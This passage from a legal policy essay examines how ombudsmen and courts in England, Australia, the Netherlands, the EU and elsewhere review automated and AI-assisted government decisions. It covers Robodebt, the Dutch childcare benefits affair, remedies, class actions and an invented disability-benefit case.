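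In spring 2026 Anjinho also had open inquiries into how the Commission oversees the writing of AI standards and into possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

### Robodebt and the report that missed the legal question

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed rules rather than a language model, is the best-documented example of an ombudsman investigating an automated system that turned out to be unlawful.

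From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If a person did not supply details for each fortnight, the system spread the annual figure evenly. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. If the tax record showed her as employed all year, the system would divide her total earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. It would then calculate that she had been overpaid.

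The department had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year but expected to make 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. Complaints followed, and Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, opened an investigation on his own initiative. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes people who could not get a clear explanation of their debts or find payslips from years earlier. One woman's debt of A$5,874.53 was reduced to zero, and another's fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 after she handed in her payslips.

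Much of the report shows how many kinds of fault can count as maladministration. The department's early letters left out the telephone number of its compliance helpline and did not explain the averaging. Staff at its service centres did not always understand the system. The department had not modelled how many debts would be too high. Glenn thought it unfair to expect people to produce old records that the department had the legal power to request from employers. After his office raised concerns, the department had already stopped adding a 10 per cent recovery fee automatically in some cases.

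But Glenn also said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. They were accurate only in the sense that the system's arithmetic was correct. The law required the department to work out what someone had earned in each fortnight, and an annual average could not establish that. Glenn did not say in his report whether averaging was lawful.

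A draft by Glenn's office questioned the scheme's legality, but the final version did not, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Glenn later testified that he should have referred the question to a tribunal. The departments had also withheld key documents. Lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. Glenn's office received that advice along with more favourable advice from 2017 and a misleading account of why the two differed. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman.

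The department agreed to all eight of Glenn's recommendations and resumed the scheme, which it had paused in January 2017. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying out the recommendations. Five months later the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the government soon abandoned it.

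A Federal Court judge approved a class action settlement in June 2021. Jenkins (2021) reported in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* that the judge found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Two class members later appealed because they thought the compensation was inadequate, and in June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside part of the 2021 orders.

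A royal commission found in 2023 that Glenn's report had given the robodebt scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The commission criticised him for not getting outside legal advice or recommending that anyone else get it.

Since 15 February 2025, Australian departments and their staff have been legally required to use their best endeavours to help the ombudsman, who can now also access their records remotely. These reforms should make concealment harder, but they might not have saved the 2017 investigation, because Glenn's office could already demand documents on pain of prosecution. Fellows reports in *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024* that the office never used that power.

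An ombudsman could make the same mistake with a language model by persuading a department to improve its prompts, train its staff and tell applicants about the tool, without asking whether the law allowed officials to decide cases that way. The ombudsman's report would then make the department's legal position look stronger than it was.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch ombudsman recognised early that families receiving childcare allowances had been treated unjustly, but the government did not put this right. In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped paying the allowance to families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that it suspected of fraud. Officials had little evidence against most of the parents, asked for documents without making clear what was missing, and took far too long to deal with objections.

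In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families, titled "no power play but fair play" in translation. He found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to them and recommended that it apologise and compensate them. An adviser inside the authority had also recommended compensation that March, but the authority did not pay it.

Official inquiries later supported the ombudsman. An advisory committee concluded in November 2019 that the authority had been institutionally biased against the parents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the wider affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed officials, ministers, legislators and administrative judges. The government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents are now known to have been victims.

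The courts can issue binding orders, but they had not protected the parents either. Until October 2019 the Raad van State accepted the authority's view that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs had to repay the entire allowance. A parent who was a few hundred euros short could therefore owe many thousands.

The authority also used software that learned from earlier cases to select applications for closer checks. In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection regulator found that the authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as one of the risk indicators. The 2017 report had focused on how officials treated the 232 families, who had been investigated because of the agency they used. Parents could complain about stopped payments and lost documents, but not about a risk score they had never seen. An ombudsman who relies on complaints to choose investigations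 may therefore describe the harm accurately without learning that software was involved.

### Whether public bodies comply

A public body can ignore the result of an ombudsman complaint, though ombudsmen usually say this seldom happens. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, in cases closed in 2024, EU institutions accepted 89 per cent of proposed solutions and 78 per cent of suggestions for improvement. Their overall rate of satisfactory cooperation was 72 per cent.

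That overall rate also includes formal recommendations, for which the report gives no separate figure. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so institutions must have accepted fewer than 72 per cent of the recommendations. They are therefore least cooperative when a dispute is most serious. The Commission, for instance, refused to follow a recommendation to release more documents about a proposed law on child sexual abuse. The lower rate is partly because institutions that are willing to put things right often do so before the ombudsman needs to make a recommendation.

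A positive reply also counts as acceptance before anyone knows what the institution will do. Compliance figures would also have shown perfect compliance for Robodebt, because the department accepted all of the 2017 recommendations, even though it continued to run an unlawful scheme.

English law gives ombudsmen's findings slightly more force than the word "recommendation" suggests. In *Bradley* (2008), a case about lost occupational pensions, the Court of Appeal held that a minister needs a rational reason to reject PHSO's finding of maladministration, and that preferring his own view is not enough. But he can accept the finding and still refuse to pay. In December 2024 the government accepted that officials had been too slow to write to women about a rise in their pension age and apologised, but rejected the compensation PHSO had proposed.

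### Staff, discretion and suppliers

Few ombudsmen have the staff to test a model themselves. The European Ombudsman has a team of about 75 for all its work. In 2025 it opened 492 inquiries, and complaints rose by more than half. Testing one summarising tool properly could require people to read more than a thousand summaries. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit the technical side of automated decisions. Until such bodies exist, an ombudsman will mostly have to judge a department's own tests. It can do that without engineers by asking how many outputs the department checked, who chose them and what counted as a failure.

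Ombudsmen have begun using general-purpose AI too. The European Ombudsman is testing GPT@EC for tasks such as summarising large documents attached to complaints. Its staff check every output and do not use AI to decide complaints. Using the system may help them recognise typical errors. But it belongs to the European Commission, which was the subject of 65 per cent of the inquiries opened in 2024. An agreement bars the Commission's staff from seeing the ombudsman's material without permission.

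The discretion to decline cases lets a small office concentrate on those that could change a whole system. This disadvantages complainants like the Polish applicant, whose complaint led to better rules but not to a fresh look at its proposal. The ombudsman may focus on the software even when a complainant mainly wants the decision in her own case changed.

Ombudsmen supervise public bodies, not AI companies. The Australian ombudsman comes closest to an exception, since he can also, as Fellows notes, investigate contractors who provide services for government. A company that runs a benefits helpline with its own chatbot would probably be covered, but one that only licenses a model to the department could argue that it provides no service to the public. The European Ombudsman has no power over private companies. In the funding case, Anjinho could ask for EISMEA's emails with the experts, but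 if an expert had pasted the proposal into a commercial chatbot, she could not have required the company to hand over the conversation.

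## Remedies, mass errors and the choice between court and ombudsman

A court can order a remedy, while an ombudsman can only recommend one. But someone who wins a judicial review over a refused benefit usually gets a new decision rather than the money, and the department may use the same AI model to make that decision.

### What a court can order

English judges can choose among several remedies. A quashing order leaves the public body to decide again for itself. A mandatory order requires the body to do something specific. Judges use it more cautiously because it makes the court "the primary actor", as the Supreme Court explained in *Imam* (2023), a case about a disabled woman whose council had failed to house her suitably. A prohibitory order forbids an unlawful act. A declaration states that the body acted unlawfully, which may be all a claimant gets if quashing would be inappropriate.

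Claimants who prove a breach normally get some remedy. *Remedies in Judicial Review* (Kohli and Calzavara, 2026) quotes the court's warning in *Imam* that judges should refuse one only where refusal is "clearly justified". Damages are much rarer, because the court can award them only if the claimant could have won them in an ordinary lawsuit, and an unlawful decision is not enough for that. A woman whose benefit is restored may get the arrears but no compensation for the months she spent in debt, whereas an ombudsman could recommend a payment for those months.

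If the facts and the law leave only one possible answer, a German court orders the authority to grant the permit or benefit. Otherwise it orders the authority to decide again, following the court's view of the law. French judges can add instructions when they annul a decision, and in many disputes about social benefits they decide themselves what the person should receive. American courts usually send the matter back to the agency, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages.

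### A new decision from the same model

When an English court sends a decision back, it can direct the public body to decide again in accordance with the court's findings, so the breadth of those findings matters. If the judge finds only that the caseworker overlooked a hospital letter, the department can comply by adding the letter to the prompt. The model might then produce another recommendation to refuse, this time with a plausible reason for giving the letter little weight, and the second refusal would be harder to challenge than the first.

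If the judge also finds that the caseworker relied on a summary instead of considering the evidence, the department cannot lawfully repeat that process. A claimant should therefore challenge how the caseworker used the model as well as the particular mistake. She could ask for an order that a different official decide the case within 28 days, after reading the original medical evidence and before seeing any output from the model. The new official could still use the model to draft the letter after making the decision.

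An English judge might hesitate to give such detailed instructions. The department could instead offer the court a formal promise, called an undertaking, to handle the case this way. This is probably more realistic, because judges generally trust public bodies to comply with their rulings.

### Suspended and future-only orders

If thousands of claims depend on a tool, stopping it immediately could delay payments to people who qualify. Since July 2022, section 29A of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* has let English courts postpone the effect of a quashing order and attach conditions. The judge must consider, among other things, the nature of the fault, any harm to good administration, and the interests of people who would benefit from quashing and people who have relied on the public body's action.

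Kohli and Calzavara knew of only one civil case in which a court had used this power, *ECPAT UK v Kent County Council* (2023). Kent had stopped accepting some children who arrived alone to seek asylum, and many of them were living in hotels under an arrangement with the Home Office. Mr Justice Chamberlain held the arrangement unlawful but suspended the quashing order for three weeks to allow the authorities an orderly change. He also listed a further hearing to check that they had complied, which judges rarely do.

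A judge could treat an unlawful AI tool in the same way. She might give the department six weeks to replace it, on condition that officials read the original evidence in the meantime. She could then hold a hearing to check whether they had.

Section 29A also allows a quashing order that applies only to the future. This would be much worse for people the department had already refused, because the law would treat the tool's earlier use as valid. A suspended order can still apply retrospectively to those cases once it takes effect.

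### When the fault would have made no difference

An English court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the result would not have been substantially different without the fault, unless there is an exceptional public interest. The Court of Appeal warned in 2020 that judges applying this rule should be careful not to decide the merits themselves. Courts in other countries also disregard some faults, but their thresholds differ.

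| Country | When a court may disregard a fault |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | The result would very probably have been much the same |
| United States | The fault was harmless; the challenger usually has to show how it hurt her |
| Canada | Only one result is possible, so a new decision would be pointless |
| Australia | There was no realistic possibility of a different result |
| Germany | A procedural fault obviously did not affect the decision |
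| France | A procedural fault could not have affected the decision and deprived nobody of a safeguard |

A department might try to meet the English test by running the model again. If a summary left out a hospital letter, for example, the department might show that the model still recommends refusal in nine out of ten runs when the letter is included. An English judge might find this persuasive, but an Australian judge might treat the tenth run as evidence of a realistic possibility of success.

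But the court must ask what an official acting lawfully would have decided, not what the model would have recommended. Rerunning the model helps answer that only if officials nearly always follow its recommendations, and a department that says they do comes close to admitting that its officials don't decide for themselves. Evidence from the caseworker that the letter would not have changed her mind is more relevant, though courts are wary of explanations given after someone has sued.

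A department can most easily use the rule when the applicant failed a condition unrelated to the model's mistake. If a grant is available only to people under 65 and the applicant is 70, it makes no difference that the model misread her bank statement. The rule is hardest to use when the official has discretion or must decide whether to believe someone.

### The prosecutor's nonexistent case

An English judgment from October 2026 shows that a serious mistake may not help a claimant, even before the court considers remedies. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a 14-year-old boy challenged the decision to prosecute him for the alleged rape of his seven-year-old sister when he was 11. According to an earlier order in the case (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), his original grounds were mainly procedural error and a failure to consider relevant factors.

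A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had reviewed the case in April 2026 and decided to continue. The CPS disclosed her written record of that decision on 7 October, 13 days before the hearing. The record cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times, and both sides soon agreed that no such case existed. The prosecutor then said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009.

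The boy's lawyers asked to add a new ground, arguing that the legal principles in the record did not come from *JTB*, contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law. Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but refused to allow the new ground, which they thought unarguable. According to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the boy's barrister accepted that the real question was whether any of the principles was wrong, whatever source the prosecutor had cited. She also accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the rest. They gave permission for two of the boy's other grounds but then dismissed the claim.

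The judges found that the false citation had not led the prosecutor into any legal error, rather than finding the decision unlawful and withholding a remedy because the result would have been the same.

The court also made no finding about AI, and EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) notes that the judgment does not mention it. The suggestion that AI was involved comes from The Guardian, which understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. Bot Mutiny quotes the CPS as saying that the error arose from "conducting legal research using the internet" and that its policy does not allow staff to use AI to make legal decisions. The Guardian's explanation is plausible, but the case is not a ruling on a decision made with AI.

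The reasoning is still useful for such decisions. If a model invents a source for a correct statement of law, a court can check the law and ignore the source. *Horvath*, the Canadian refugee case, was decided differently because the tribunal had used an invented quotation to answer the central question. An invented fact is also more damaging than an unnecessary citation. If a model adds savings that an applicant never had and the official refuses her because of them, the department has no correct version of that reason to rely on.

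### One prompt and thousands of decisions

Suppose a department uses one prompt to summarise disability claims and refuses 20,000 people in a year. If the summaries left out an important medical document in 3 per cent of those refusals, 600 people may have lost money for the same reason. Most will not know, and a court order in one person's case does not automatically reopen the others.

A claimant might therefore want to challenge the whole system, but English law makes this difficult. In the leading case, *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a convicted sex offender challenged guidance on when the police may tell members of the public about someone's record. He argued that the guidance did not explain fully enough when the police must first hear from the person concerned. The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld it.

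The court held that a policy is unlawful if it approves or encourages unlawful conduct by the people who follow it. This can happen in three ways. The policy may misstate the law so that anyone who follows it will breach a duty. The public body may fail in a duty to give accurate legal advice. Or the body may claim to give a full account of the law but give a misleading one. The court also asked whether officials could apply the policy lawfully, or whether its requirements meant that a material and identifiable number of cases would be handled unlawfully from the outset.

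A standing prompt that told a model to ignore evidence from relatives could fail this test if the law required officials to consider that evidence, but a neutral prompt that leads to mistakes in 3 per cent of cases probably would not. The department would point out that its guidance tells caseworkers to read the original evidence, so they can use the tool lawfully. The Supreme Court rejected a broader test of unacceptable risk, partly because it had doubts about judges assessing fairness from statistics.

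Claimants can get around the decision in *A* in some ways. If the department also required caseworkers to finish so many claims an hour that nobody could read the evidence, its own requirements would make unlawful decisions inevitable. A claimant could also argue that the department, like the police in *Bridges*, failed to make reasonable inquiries or consider the effects on different groups when it adopted the tool. That argument concerns what the department did before and while using the tool, so she would not have to prove an unacceptable error rate.

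In *A*, the court accepted that a test of significant risk applies in cases about torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. An asylum applicant who faces torture if returned could also argue that this test should govern a tool used to decide asylum claims. No court appears to have ruled on that.

### Test cases, class actions and past decisions

Sales notes that the Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims that involve the same algorithm together. He suggests that judges and lawyers identify such claims and use pilot cases or techniques from group litigation. The court could decide one well-prepared case while the others wait, so that 50 claimants would not each need an expert on the same model. But someone would first have to notice that the cases are connected, which is hard if each claimant knows only that a caseworker made a mistake.

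In Germany, if more than 20 cases challenge the same official measure, an administrative court may decide one or more of them first and pause the rest. This procedure may not cover 20,000 separate refusals, because using the same prompt does not make them a single measure. An American class action can protect people who never sued, as it did for the recipients of the cancelled humanities grants. Members of the class must share a legal or factual question, and a common prompt is good evidence of one. The government could reply that each file is different and that the model made mistakes in only some of them.

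Courts may be reluctant to reopen old decisions if doing so would cause chaos. Sales recalls that English judges have said they will enforce the law even if chaos results, but he found it hard to identify a case in which a court expected chaos and still granted a remedy. In several cases, judges cited bad consequences for the public as an extra reason to refuse a remedy. He suggests that courts may have to design orders that do justice to the parties without forcing a department to scrap an expensive and generally effective system.

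The department could recheck past refusals in an orderly way, starting with the people who lost the most money. If an official can compare a summary with its file in 30 minutes, checking all 20,000 refusals would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six full-time staff. A judge could make the recheck a condition of suspending a quashing order, which would give the department time without abandoning the 600 people whose evidence went missing.

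Sales also mentions his earlier idea that courts could refer possible systemic problems to an expert commission able to examine algorithms. The commission could supply the technical knowledge that judges and most ombudsmen lack. He envisaged experts examining a system's code, but this would be less informative with a general-purpose model. The commission would instead have to run the department's prompt on many files and have people check the results.

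A commission would not make the legal test easier to meet. Even if it established that 3 per cent of summaries left out important evidence, the court would still ask under *A* whether caseworkers could use the tool lawfully. The commission's findings would be more useful for showing that a department had not made adequate inquiries, or for designing a remedy. A department might also misuse the commission's approval of a tool as proof that its own decisions were lawful, much as the ombudsman's report lent legitimacy to Robodebt.

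### The growth in claims and complaints

People who challenge government decisions in court now have to wait behind more cases. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that claimants in England and Wales made 2,953 applications for judicial review in 2024, 3,647 in 2025 and 2,630 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be 5,260, 44 per cent more than in 2025. Most of the recent growth has been in areas such as planning, housing and social security rather than immigration or crime. According to Local Government Lawyer, applications in the last quarter of 2025 were already at their highest level since early 2017.

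Some judges think AI is partly responsible. Chamberlain, who heads the Administrative Court, told a meeting in June 2026 that he suspected people without lawyers were using AI to file claims. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court Judge raises concerns over litigants in person* (2026) reports that Mr Justice Kimblin made a similar complaint when he dismissed a claim against Staffordshire County Council. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2026) quotes him as saying he had never read the word "academicity" until that week, when two claimants without lawyers used it in separate cases.

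An odd word in two documents may suggest that the claimants used similar software, but it is weak evidence about 2,630 applications. Guy and Tomlinson would find it striking if AI had greatly increased judicial reviews, because one might expect more effect on complaints, which cost little or nothing to make. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, quote the head of a commission who called AI use "the only reasonable inference" for the growth in its caseload. His confidence is hard to justify by inference alone, because the number and quality of official decisions also affect how many people object to them.

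The European Ombudsman's experience is somewhat better evidence. The European Ombudsman (2026) reported handling 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before, and believed this was partly because AI tools suggest the office to people seeking help with the EU administration. Inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492, so there was roughly one for every seven complaints, compared with one for every five or six in 2024. This change would make sense if chatbots were sending people to the wrong office, and the ombudsman has taken steps to reduce complaints outside its remit. It could also mean that staff had less time for each complaint.

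More complaints are not necessarily a bad sign, since a chatbot may help someone who cannot afford a lawyer discover a right of appeal. It may also help someone else write a long submission for a hopeless claim. Either way, a judge or an ombudsman's caseworker has to read the result. Longer queues make it riskier for a claimant to wait for the outcome of one route before starting another.

### A refused disability benefit

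In an invented case, Mrs Lane, who has a spinal injury, makes a claim in October 2026 for Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England. She sends a consultant's letter saying she cannot walk more than 20 metres. If that is right, she should receive the higher rate of the benefit's mobility part, worth about £80 a week.

On 11 January 2027 the Department for Work and Pensions refuses her claim. The decision letter says there is no specialist evidence about her walking. She cannot understand this, so on 14 January she asks for her personal data and asks whether anyone used AI. On 5 February, a few days before the one-month limit, she asks the department to reconsider and puts the consultant's letter on top of the papers.

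Her data arrive on 12 February. They include a model's summary of her file, which does not mention the consultant's letter. On 8 March the department upholds its refusal, again without discussing the letter. She now has several possible ways to challenge the decision.

| Route | Time limit | Cost to her | What it can find | What she can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal appeal | 8 April 2027, one month after the reconsideration | No fee | How far she can walk and whether she qualifies | The benefit, with arrears |
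| Judicial review of the January refusal | Promptly, and by about 10 April 2027 | Court fees, and perhaps the department's legal costs if she loses | Whether the department acted unlawfully | Usually a new decision |
| Parliamentary Ombudsman | Complaint to her MP by 12 February 2028, a year after she learned about the summary | Free | Whether poor administration caused her an injustice | A recommended apology, payment or change in practice |

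Mrs Lane should appeal to the tribunal. It can read the consultant's letter, ask her about her walking and award the benefit without deciding why the model left the letter out. If it finds in her favour a year after she claimed, she will be owed about £4,160 in arrears at 2026 rates. A judicial review would take longer to get her any money, and a judge would almost certainly refuse permission because she has an adequate right of appeal.

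A disability charity that wanted to challenge the department's use of the tool would find judicial review more useful, because the tribunal cannot order the department to test or withdraw it. The charity would need evidence about more than one summary, and would have to argue either that the arrangements made unlawful decisions inevitable or that the department had not made proper inquiries.

Mrs Lane can complain to an ombudsman without losing her right to appeal or sue, but the complaint does not extend her deadlines for doing so. If she complained in February and waited until June for a reply, she would miss both April dates. The tribunal can accept a late appeal, and a court can extend time for judicial review, but she could not count on either. The court rules do not allow her and the department to extend the time limit for judicial review by agreement. Complaints to the European Ombudsman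 and to France's Defender of Rights do not extend court deadlines either.

Mrs Lane's right of appeal also limits what the UK ombudsman will examine, so she should let the tribunal decide whether she qualifies and complain separately about how the department handled her evidence. She must first use the department's complaints procedure and then go to the Independent Case Examiner, who reviews complaints about the department, before asking her MP to refer the case to the ombudsman.

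The choice would be harder if she had been refused a discretionary grant with no right of appeal. Judicial review would then be the only way to have the refusal quashed, and she would need to act within weeks. She might still prefer the ombudsman if the grant were worth £300, because the legal costs could be many times that amount. But if the ombudsman declined her complaint, it would probably be too late by then to go to court.

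If the tribunal awards Mrs Lane her benefit, the department can pay her and keep using the same prompt for everyone else. Her complaint to the ombudsman may then be the only reason anyone checks whether other people's medical letters are missing too.
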